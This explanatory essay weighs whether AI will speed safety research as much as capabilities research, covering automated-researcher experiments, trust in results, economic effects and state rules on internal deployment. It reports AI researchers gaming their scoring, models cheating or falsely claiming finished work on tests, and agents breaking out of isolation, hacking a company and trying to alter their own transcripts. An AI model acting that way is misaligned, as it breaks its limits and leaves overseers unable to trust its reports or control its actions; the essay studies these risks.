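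Safety researchers today also have to consider whether later, AI-assisted work will supersede theirs. Shlegeris (2022), in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect*, argues that in a slow takeoff, less capable systems show many of the same faults first, and the companies that build them work on those faults anyway. Companies would also use simple versions of some natural safety techniques by default, such as having existing AI help people judge newer AI's answers. In that case, today's researchers should look for problems that industry would neglect. In a fast takeoff, the danger never becomes much more obvious than it is now, and people who already worry about it do most of the safety research.

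If laboratories automate AI research first, the less capable systems still exist, but mostly inside those laboratories. Whether anyone works on their faults therefore depends on the staff of a few laboratories rather than on a large industry.

AI-assisted researchers might also redo today's work very quickly, but doing it now can still save time when little is left. At ten times the present pace, a two-year project takes about ten weeks. If a dangerous system is four months away by then, ten weeks is more than half of the remaining time, and finishing the project beforehand frees those weeks for other work. Good tests of whether a model is deceiving people are even less likely to be wasted, because automated researchers can use them to check whether their own ideas work.

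Researchers at universities, charities and government institutes can take part in safety research only if they can study the relevant systems. Commercial release would give them access, but a laboratory could also let a hundred of them use a model that it had not released to customers, which would not affect the economy. Without access, they would add little to the amount of work done. If AI made a laboratory group ten times as fast, the group would do in four months what a university group of the same size, still working at the old pace, would need more than three years to do.

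Outsiders may matter more for noticing that everyone in a field is asking the wrong question. A commenter on *Automated alignment is harder than you think* recalls that aircraft flew into the ground while the autopilot did exactly what its specification required. Engineers had been checking whether the automation met the specification. Human-factors researchers from outside the field introduced ideas such as mode confusion, in which the pilot is mistaken about what the autopilot is doing.

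### The ratio of two speed-ups

Suppose dangerous AI is three years away at the present pace. Let c be the factor by which capabilities research, the work of making AI more able, speeds up, and let s be the factor for safety research. Dangerous AI then arrives in 3/c years. Safety researchers work s times as fast during that time, so the amount they get done, in years of work at the present pace, is

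3 × s / c

| Speed-up of capabilities research (c) | Speed-up of safety research (s) | Time until dangerous AI | Safety work done by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 years | 3 years' worth |
| 3 | 3 | 12 months | 3 years' worth |
| 10 | 10 | 3.6 months | 3 years' worth |
| 10 | 3 | 3.6 months | 0.9 years' worth |
| 10 | 1 | 3.6 months | 0.3 years' worth |
| 3 | 10 | 12 months | 10 years' worth |

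The first three rows end with the same amount of safety work, although the third takeoff is ten times as fast as the first. The amount depends only on the ratio of s to c. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith worries most about the case in the fifth row, where AI massively accelerates capabilities research while safety research still depends on slow, scarce human labor. He calls this a recipe for disaster unless little safety research is needed.

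Nobody knows how much safety research is needed. If two years' worth is enough, the speed-up in safety research (s) has to be at least two-thirds of the speed-up in capabilities research (c). If ten years' worth is needed, even equal speed-ups would not be enough, and somebody would have to slow capabilities research down. *Alignment is not solved* says the problem increasingly looks solvable, but it also lists worrying signs in early models trained heavily by trial and error, such as o3, which "lies a lot".

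Even if AI speeds up capabilities and safety research equally, it leaves less time for steps that nobody can hurry, such as human review and deliberation. Suppose dangerous AI is three years away at the current pace of research, and a safety project takes twelve months, of which ten are research and two are people checking the result and deciding what to do about it. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times as fast (c = 10), the project takes three months, so safety work speeds up only fourfold (s = 4). Dangerous AI then arrives in 3.6 months, by which time researchers have finished what would now take 1.2 years. If AI makes both kinds of research only three times as fast, they finish 2.25 years' worth. If it makes them a hundred times as fast, dangerous AI arrives in 11 days, before anybody has finished a single review.

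This assumes that each project builds on the one before. If the projects were independent, enough reviewers could check many of them at once, and the delay would matter less.

A delay in speeding up safety research also does more damage in a faster takeoff. If capabilities research becomes ten times as fast today and safety research does so two months later, safety researchers get through 1.5 years' worth of work, rather than the three years' worth they would have done without the delay. If both speed-ups are threefold, they still get through 2.7 years' worth with the same delay.

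Laboratories can also change the ratio deliberately. In the row of the table where c is 10 and s is 3, suppose that 2% of a laboratory's AI researchers work on safety and that λ is 0.5, so that ten times as many researchers work about 3.2 times as fast. Raising the safety share to 20% would raise s to about 9.5 and lower c only to about 9. The safety work done before dangerous AI would rise from 0.9 to about 3.2 years' worth. The gain is this large because so few of the AI researchers worked on safety at first. The laboratory could also give each new model to its safety researchers a month before anybody used it for capabilities research. With s at 10, that month would add ten months' worth of safety work.

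Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks the risk is "very elastic to how much people try". He has written that political will for international coordination and significant investment in safety work could together reduce the existential risk from misaligned AI to 7%. But extra effort would help much less if s were low because nobody could tell good safety research from bad. In that case, ten times as many AI researchers would mostly produce more work of unknown quality.

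### Which kind of research speeds up more

In April 2024, Jenner guessed that automation would speed up much machine-learning research tenfold, but research that is mostly thinking perhaps only twofold. These guesses give a rough range for the ratio. If all safety research were mostly thinking, safety researchers would do 0.6 years' worth of work. But Jenner's own research was on safety, and he thought that automating just the coding and the running of experiments would make it ten times as fast "pretty easily". He was also unsure how much waiting for experiments, or a shortage of chips, would slow research at the leading laboratories. Any such slowdown would lower c.

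Much safety research probably falls between his two cases. If half of a project is coding and experiments, which AI makes ten times as fast, and half is thinking, which it makes twice as fast, the whole project goes 3.3 times as fast. With c at 10, that leaves one year's worth of safety work. Thinking would then take up five-sixths of the researchers' time, so speeding up coding further would barely help.

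In one forecast, AI speeds up capabilities research before safety research. The forecaster rated five areas of each from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with higher ratings where automation should help more. The weighted average was 6.45 for capabilities research and 5.21 for safety research.

The two most heavily weighted factors favour different fields. Capabilities research averages 7.5 for quality of feedback and safety research 3.4, because a laboratory can measure whether a model trains faster much more easily than whether it is honest. Safety research averages 8.1 for how far extra labour helps without extra chips, and capabilities research 4.5. The result depends heavily on how much chips matter. Doubling the weight on the second factor shrinks the gap between the two fields' overall averages from 1.24 to about 0.15. A shortage of chips for experiments, which may be the most serious obstacle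 to the software feedback loop, would help safety research keep up with capabilities research.

The forecaster spent about a week on the exercise and combined their own ratings with those of three AI systems. The ratings also don't translate into speed-ups, so they suggest that c will exceed s but not by how much.

A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* gives a more basic reason to expect the same order. A laboratory can in the end check its progress on capabilities against something objective, such as revenue, and can try again if an attempt fails. In safety research it has to rely on human judgement, and it might not survive a serious enough mistake. The commenter concludes that capabilities research may be easier to automate, however hard people work on automating safety research. Carlsmith replies that he thinks this is very possible, and that norms or laws to restrain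 the least cautious developers would therefore matter even if automated safety research succeeded.

### Experiments with automated safety researchers

Two experiments in 2026 tested how well AI could do safety research by itself. Both involved researchers at Anthropic, which sells the AI they used, and in both the AI worked on problems that could be scored automatically.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a problem that resembles people supervising AI more capable than themselves. A weak model labels examples, often wrongly, for instance by picking the better of two chatbot replies. A stronger model then learns the task from these labels. A training method's score is the share of the performance gap it closes between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels. If the weak model is right 60% of the time and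 the strong model could reach 80%, a method that gets the strong model to 75% scores 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The AI researchers, who shared their code and findings, reached 0.97 after five more days and a combined 800 hours of work, which cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour. They did much worse when nobody suggested a different starting direction to each, because they soon settled on similar ideas.

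The AI researchers' methods didn't always work on other tasks and models. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, but that the second best made the coding results worse. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a percentage point, too small to distinguish from noise. The AI researchers tended to exploit peculiarities of the small models and data they were working with.

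The AI researchers also exploited the scoring. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it had the strong model ignore its teacher and choose that answer. Others changed one answer at a time and worked out the correct labels from changes in the score. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, but they caught and disqualified the entries. The AI researchers could also submit as many attempts as they liked, so even the winning score is probably somewhat inflated.

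*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) covers ten faults that a model might plausibly show in ordinary use, such as deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, or obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each fault, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed ways to train a small open model, and tested each method in a run of about 30 minutes on one chip. They had up to 48 hours and weren't allowed to copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

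Three to five public tests measured each fault. Each test measured how much of the gap to a perfect result a method closed, and the method's score was the geometric mean of these shares. With two tests, a method that closed 80% of the gap on one and 20% on the other would score 40%, below the ordinary average of 50%, and a method that made no improvement on one of them would score zero. A separate check rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

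According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the winning methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. They also helped on a test the automated researchers never saw and on models up to 4.7 times as large. This is better evidence of transfer than the April experiment provided, though most of the larger models were still small by commercial standards.

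Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human safety researchers, with an average of 2.5 years' experience, to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. The AI researchers beat the best human idea on all seven faults for which people submitted one. This comparison favors the AI because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the AI result is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

It also shows that using AI saved money more than time. The AI team took 6.4 hours on average to overtake the best human idea, not much less than the eight hours each person had. But running five AI researchers for 6.4 hours at about $4 an hour each cost about $130, plus the cost of the chips for training, while eight hours of a human researcher's time at the study's rate of $150 an hour cost $1,200. A laboratory could afford to run thousands of such AI researchers, so s could become very large for problems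 of this kind. The speedup for safety research as a whole would depend on how many of its problems are of this kind.

Another trial more closely resembled the plan to have each generation of AI help with the next. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its safety training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a method that used only about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on an audit of simulated conversations, compared with 72% for the released model. However, Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the early version's score on that same audit, which covered only the ten faults, so the similar scores don't show that the two versions were about equally safe.

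Neither experiment measured c. The same AI can improve capabilities wherever progress can be scored, so fast progress on these safety problems doesn't show that safety research would keep pace with capabilities. Chen and colleagues point out that some faults are too new or too rare for anyone to have built a test for them. They also note that they didn't check whether their improvements would survive extensive further training.

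They also worry that safety research will slow down relative to capabilities research as AI improves. Harder faults may appear only when AI works for days at a time, so an AI researcher could no longer try hundreds of ideas in half-hour runs. A critic of the forecast described above expects long tasks to hurt capabilities research more. Once AI can do most week-long tasks, its developers need longer ones to tell whether a new version is better, whereas many safety tests can stay short. Both could be right about different problems. A laboratory can quickly tell whether training has become more efficient or whether a model flatters users, but not whether AI has become better at running a year-long project or would stay honest through months of work.

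### Whether anybody could trust the results

In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, Carlsmith separates the question of whether laboratories can safely automate safety research from the question of whether they can then do enough of it. The ratio of s to c concerns only the second question, and three years' worth of safety research is of little use if it is wrong and nobody can tell.

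Bowkis and colleagues, who work at Britain's AI Security Institute, argue that this could happen even if the AIs doing the research aren't trying to deceive anyone. Their concern is tasks that lack a clear standard of success and that people systematically misjudge. A laboratory can't safely give a powerful AI the chance to do serious harm and watch what it does, so it has to study substitutes, such as how honestly the AI answers test questions, and judge how much they reveal. Then it has to combine the results into one estimate of whether the AI is safe.

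The results of several safety studies are hard to combine because the studies may share the same mistake. Suppose ten studies each conclude that an AI system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same assumption, and the 20% is the chance that this assumption is false, the chance that all ten are wrong is still 20%. Studies done by copies of one model are especially likely to share an assumption that nobody has noticed, because the copies were trained on the same data.

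People make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's mistakes to be harder to find. Developers train AI to produce work that human judges approve of, so the errors that remain are mostly ones the judges miss. AI may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as giving a file a name that reveals the purpose of a test to the model being tested. And it may produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry.

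In physics, later experiments usually expose errors. Physicists long believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, and gave up the idea after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. AI safety researchers may not have 18 years to correct a mistake. If they wrongly judge a dangerous system to be safe, the laboratory may deploy it before anyone finds the error.

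There is already some evidence that AI does unreliable work. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time. Chen and colleagues found cheating in only 39 of the 1,601 attempts by their AI researchers. In most of those, the AI resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Its written reasoning often revealed the cheating, but that may not be true of future models.

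A common reply is that checking work is easier than producing it. Jan Leike, a safety researcher who later worked on the April experiment, told 80,000 Hours that this is true of many tasks, including alignment research. The experiment partly supports this claim, because Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the AI's methods than they would have needed to come up with them. But they expect AI to eventually produce ideas that are harder to verify if developers reward it only for its results.

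Another commenter on Carlsmith's essay objects that if an AI reviewer reports that a paper has missed something important, a person can usually confirm it, but a person can't confirm a report that nothing is missing. Carlsmith answers that, as long as the AI isn't deliberately holding back, capabilities research has much the same difficulty, for instance when a laboratory asks AI to suggest better designs for language models. That is a good answer about the ratio s/c, because a difficulty that slows both kinds of research equally leaves the ratio unchanged. It's a weaker answer about the stakes, because a laboratory that overlooks a better design loses some efficiency, while one that overlooks a flaw in its safety research might lose control of its AI.

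Carlsmith mainly proposes automating the checkable part of safety research first. He thinks much of the field is like ordinary science, in which experiments or formal proofs can settle disagreements. Some of it is closer to philosophy, where people can only think about whether an argument is right. He would have AI do a huge amount of the first kind of work and use the results to find better ways of checking the second. For example, researchers could have two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question that experts can answer but the judges can't, and measure how often the judges reach the right answer. Bowkis and colleagues suggest similar tests, but they question whether a method that works when somebody knows the answer will also work when nobody does.

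He also expects commercial pressure to help, since companies that want AI to do other kinds of science have to solve many of the same evaluation problems. But this help may come too late if laboratories automate capabilities research well before the other sciences. They could then lose much of the time they needed for safety research before anyone has a commercial reason to solve those problems.

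Carlsmith suggests that s needn't fall to human speed, because people could evaluate the work as AI produces it and intervene only if they find a problem, instead of approving every result before the research continues. This works if they find problems soon enough. If c is 10, a reviewer who takes six months to find a serious error finds it more than two months after the dangerous system arrives.

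## Which consequences depend on the wider economy

Suppose safety research goes equally well in two worlds. In both, a laboratory builds an AI in 2030 that is better than people at all cognitive work and does what its developers intend. In one world, AI already does a third of all office work by then. In the other, it does 2%, and most people's lives have changed little. Any difference in what happens next comes from the economy, so safety research can't settle it.

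### How much warning people get

If AI has already changed the wider economy, people will have watched it take over parts of their own jobs, and finance ministries will have seen the effect on tax receipts. Otherwise, everyone has to rely on announcements, demonstrations and accidents for warning.

Consequences that don't depend on the wider economy can still be alarming. Chan and colleagues recount that in July 2026, OpenAI set roughly 1,200 AI agents to complete hacking tests in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with the transcripts of their actions. Within three months, while AI had still changed the economy very little, OpenAI had published hundreds of mathematical manuscripts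 by a model it hadn't released.

Chan and colleagues suggest that AI could become superhuman at hacking and mathematics long before it becomes superhuman in general, which would give society more time to respond. The events of 2026 might be the start of such a period, but nobody outside the laboratories knows how far the unreleased models' other abilities lag behind these two.

Accidents are also an unreliable warning. The agents attacked another company, and that company could raise the alarm. If the agents had sabotaged only OpenAI's own experiments, the public might never have heard about it.

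Several American states were already asking laboratories for information. California's governor signed a law on advanced AI in September 2025 and New York's signed one in December, so neither law was a response to the attack. New York then rewrote its law to be more like California's. By October 2026 Illinois had one too, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and all three focused on transparency, safety plans and incident reports. California's and New York's laws, at least, did not limit how fast a laboratory may automate its research. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, described the federal government as still working through similar questions.

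Singer and colleagues call the difficulty an evidence dilemma. Governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. The dilemma is worse when the wider economy hasn't changed yet, because job losses and other evidence that would persuade most voters appear only after AI has gained the abilities that cause them.

A warning is useful only if it comes early enough to act on. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, about a year after the governor signed it. A laboratory working at ten times the old pace would make ten years of progress in that time. California's law took effect three months after it was signed, enough time for 2.5 years of progress at that pace. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in.

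### Defences that somebody has to make and install

AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines. But Chan and colleagues point out that a virus copies itself and spreads on its own, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one person at a time.

Suppose an outbreak begins with 100 cases and grows at a constant rate until enough people are vaccinated. The table leaves out immunity and precautions.

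| Time for cases to double | Time to design the vaccine | Time to make and give it | Cases by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 10 weeks | 30 weeks | 105 million |
| 14 days | almost none | 30 weeks | 3.3 million |
| 10 days | almost none | 30 weeks | 210 million |
| 10 days | almost none | 20 weeks | 1.6 million |

Faster design alone prevents about 97% of the cases. If an attacker also uses AI and the virus spreads slightly faster as a result, that gain disappears. Saving another ten weeks would more than restore it, but that time has to be saved in factories and clinics.

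The factories and clinics don't need to use AI. A government could pay for spare vaccine plants and stocks of protective equipment even if nobody in the economy used AI. This consequence depends more on the economy's physical preparations than on how widely firms have adopted AI, though wide adoption might have made those preparations cheaper.

Attack and defence are better matched in computer security, where Chan and colleagues think both could move at the speed of AI but that human organisations could still slow the defenders down. An AI might write a fix for a hospital's software in an hour, but the hospital might then take a month to test and install it.

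The wider economy is more vulnerable to outside attackers if it lags because organisations are slow to adopt AI than if it lags because laboratories release models late. If a laboratory keeps its best model to itself, hospitals can't use it, but neither can criminals unless somebody steals it. If the laboratory releases the model and most organisations are slow to adopt it, criminals can start using it the same day while hospitals take years. Staged access helps because selected organisations can look for weaknesses in their own systems before everybody else has the model.

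Physical bottlenecks also slow attackers. Somebody who asks an AI to design a new weapon still has to obtain the materials and build it. Chan and colleagues allow that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology very much, because running experiments, setting up supply chains for specialised materials and complying with regulation all take time. In that case, the world might have years to prepare for the new weapons, though not for hacking.

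### Whether workers and institutions have adapted

An AI model doesn't cause job losses in the wider economy while it is used only inside a laboratory. If the wider economy stays unchanged during that time, the danger is that the losses come later and all at once.

Suppose AI eventually displaces 10 million office workers, and colleges can retrain a million people a year. If the losses come evenly over ten years, nobody waits for a place, but if they all come within one year, the average wait is four and a half years. Retirement also helps more in the slower case, because with forty-year careers, about a quarter of workers retire over ten years but only one in forty in a single year.

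However, a jump in ability need not cause all the losses in one year, because licensing, liability and the effort of reorganising firms would still delay the use of AI after its release. For all the losses to come in one year, these obstacles would have to fall quickly, which is more likely if the new AI is good at removing them.

Institutions in the changed world can learn from small cases before they face large ones. By 2030, judges there have heard many disputes about AI's mistakes, and unemployment offices have found out which forms of help work. In the unchanged world, these institutions have to improvise. Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out that understanding and responding to a new technology already takes years, and that rapid progress could push governments into hasty measures, such as overly broad or unenforceable restrictions. They also think it could make politicians focus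 on the problem, and that better AI forecasting could help them adapt.

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments write emergency plans for large effects on employment and start using AI safely in their own policy work, so that they can respond faster. A ministry that had never used AI would find it hard to begin during a crisis.

The unchanged world has one advantage, that little depends on AI. When OpenAI stopped using its frontier models internally for 11 days in 2026, this mainly set back its own research. If hospitals and payment systems had been running on those models, switching the models off might have done more damage than leaving them on. In the unchanged world, people can still turn AI off and go back to working as they did before. They lose that option as AI takes over more of the work and staff with the old skills leave.

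### Whether a few people gain power over everyone else

States, companies and branches of government restrain one another, but Chan and colleagues argue that this works only while nobody can far out-think and out-execute the rest. If AI has already changed the wider economy, courts, newspapers and rival firms have AI that may be nearly as good as the best. But if AI research is automated before the wider economy changes, a few people at one laboratory or in one government could have the equivalent of millions of expert researchers while everyone else has last year's model or none.

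A state in that position might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, particularly in hacking. Its rivals might foresee this and threaten or attack that state first. People with secret access to the AI could also use it to persuade key decision-makers. Chan, Padarath and colleagues add that automating research weakens a check inside the laboratory. A project that needs five researchers instead of hundreds has far fewer people who could object to it.

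But an unchanged economy makes it harder to hold on to power. Rulers need soldiers to obey and clerks to collect taxes, and both can refuse. Chan and colleagues warn that automating key state functions could reduce the number of people whose cooperation rulers need. In an unchanged economy, the state has automated few of those functions, so refusal still matters. Hacking and persuasion might be enough to cripple an opponent, but ruling a country for years probably requires people or machines that act in the physical world. A small group would need time to build those machines.

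The balance of power also depends on who has access to the AI. A laboratory could let auditors, courts and legislators use a model that is not for sale, as it could with outside safety researchers. Chan and colleagues recommend giving citizens and civil society timely access to AI that can help them detect and contest unlawful uses of it. Competitors and open models would have a similar effect if they stayed close behind the laboratory.

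Chan and colleagues note that if the power to slow AI research is badly designed, a government could use it to hold back every company except one it favours.

### What laboratories must report about internal use

Warning and checks on power both require people outside AI laboratories to know what the laboratories are doing. Outsiders learn about a product on sale from users' reports, independent research, press coverage and competitors' scrutiny. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that none of these sources exist for a model used only inside the company. Studying the public version may not help much either, because companies often use internal versions that comply with any request, and can give them permission to change code or start training runs.

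California's law, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. New York's is called the RAISE Act, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) gives the date on which it takes effect as 1 January 2027. Both cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The duties concerning internal use apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million a year, which in California means about five to eight companies, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?*

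The European column below follows Kwon and Casper's January 2026 reading of the EU's AI Act and its code of practice.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing the risks of internal use | The company must publish how it does this | The same | Probably required once a company puts a system into service for its own use |
| Regular reports | Confidential summary, normally every three months | The same | A general description of the company's safety processes; detailed reports only when a model goes on the market |
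| Reporting serious incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Required at any stage of a model's life |

California and New York both shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Unlike New York, California protects employees who report dangers. New York makes large developers register every two years. Companies that spend billions on computing can easily afford the fines, which reach $1 million per violation in California, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), and $3 million for repeat violations in New York.

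Kwon and Casper find three gaps in these rules, one of which is scope. Both states require a company to review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" internally, but neither law defines the word, so a company might describe months of ordinary use as testing. The EU exempts systems built solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think a laboratory couldn't use this exemption for AI that speeds up its commercial research, but nobody has tested where the exemption ends.

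Another gap is that a model can change substantially between assessments. A company might assess a model in January, then train it further every day in February and connect it to new tools. By March the model could be much more capable, though no single change counted as material under the company's own criteria. If progress were ten times faster, the three months between summaries would bring as much progress as 2.5 years did before.

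The last is information. Regulators in both states receive summaries but not the test results behind them, and neither law provides a way to check whether the summaries are accurate. Kwon and Casper also worry that regulators can't question companies they don't know about. That seems a smaller problem than not knowing what companies are running, at least while so few can afford to train the largest models and regulators know who most of them are.

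The $500 million revenue threshold could also exempt some laboratories from sending either state quarterly summaries of internal risks. A laboratory that put research entirely before products, as Safe Superintelligence has said it will, could train a model above the size limit while earning less than that. It would still have to report serious incidents. The companies most committed to automating research first could therefore have the fewest duties to report on it.

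In the text published by the New York State Senate, loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. The Hugging Face attack would probably have had to qualify under another provision, which covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents' attempt to alter their transcripts might meet that description, but the company would be the first to judge whether it did.

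"Catastrophic risk" in the same text means a risk of more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, from weapons, crimes a model commits without human supervision, or a model that evades control. A tenfold acceleration of AI research falls outside this definition, so a laboratory could honestly report that its internal models posed little catastrophic risk without disclosing that its research had become ten times as fast. The definitions also omit the case of a few people using an obedient model to gain power.

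Modest rules can still be defended as a start. The American Enterprise Institute considers transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Singer and colleagues hope that company reports will provide the evidence for better policies, though one of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Singer and colleagues also accept that California still has to strengthen independent assessment and respond to AI that fully automates AI research. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) is harsher and finds that the law only makes companies disclose their intentions. An earlier California bill would have required audits and created a dedicated regulator, but the governor vetoed it.

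### Indicators of a change inside a laboratory

Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose fourteen measures of automated research and its effects. They suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps of figures combined across the industry, and consider four of the measures most promising for it:

- how much AI contributes to high-stakes decisions, such as whether to begin a large training run
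- how often AI systems try to subvert research, for example by sabotaging experiments or hiding misbehaviour
- how a company divides its computing power among different research activities
- what share of research spending goes on computing

None of these indicators is reliable alone. Spending on computing could rise because AI was replacing researchers or because the company was training a larger model. A company might record few attempts at subversion because its AI behaved well or because the AI concealed them. The indicators are more informative together. If a company shifted computing power from training to running AI researchers, and AI also took part in more of its important decisions, the company would probably be automating its research.

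The four measures still don't show how fast AI is improving. Another of the fourteen comes closer by tracking how much less computing power a model needs each year to reach a given score. A laboratory whose research had sped up would normally show a large and sustained improvement on this measure. However, the computing power needed to score 50% could fall sharply while the best score anybody could achieve stayed at 75%. In their September 2026 paper, Chan and colleagues include such efficiency improvements among the figures that governments should consider requiring.

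Combining the figures across the industry would protect commercial secrets but could hide the change that matters, a large speedup at one laboratory. If one of five laboratories worked at ten times its old pace and the other four hadn't sped up, the average would be 2.8 times the old pace, which would look like a moderate speedup everywhere. At least some officials would need each company's figures to find the fast laboratory.

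Outsiders can estimate a few of the measures without any new law. Chan, Padarath and colleagues think independent groups could use public sources to estimate how many researchers a company employs and how it uses its computing power. One visible sign of automation would be a company employing fewer researchers while spending more on chips, though this might appear late if companies kept their staff to supervise the AI.

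Closer supervision would work faster. American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with real-time access to monitoring data, and Kwon and Casper contrast this with the little that AI laboratories must disclose. An inspector inside a laboratory might notice an acceleration within weeks. New York's governor and legislators won't receive their first annual report under the RAISE Act until 2028. It will contain anonymised, combined information about incidents, and the law doesn't require it to cover the speed of research.
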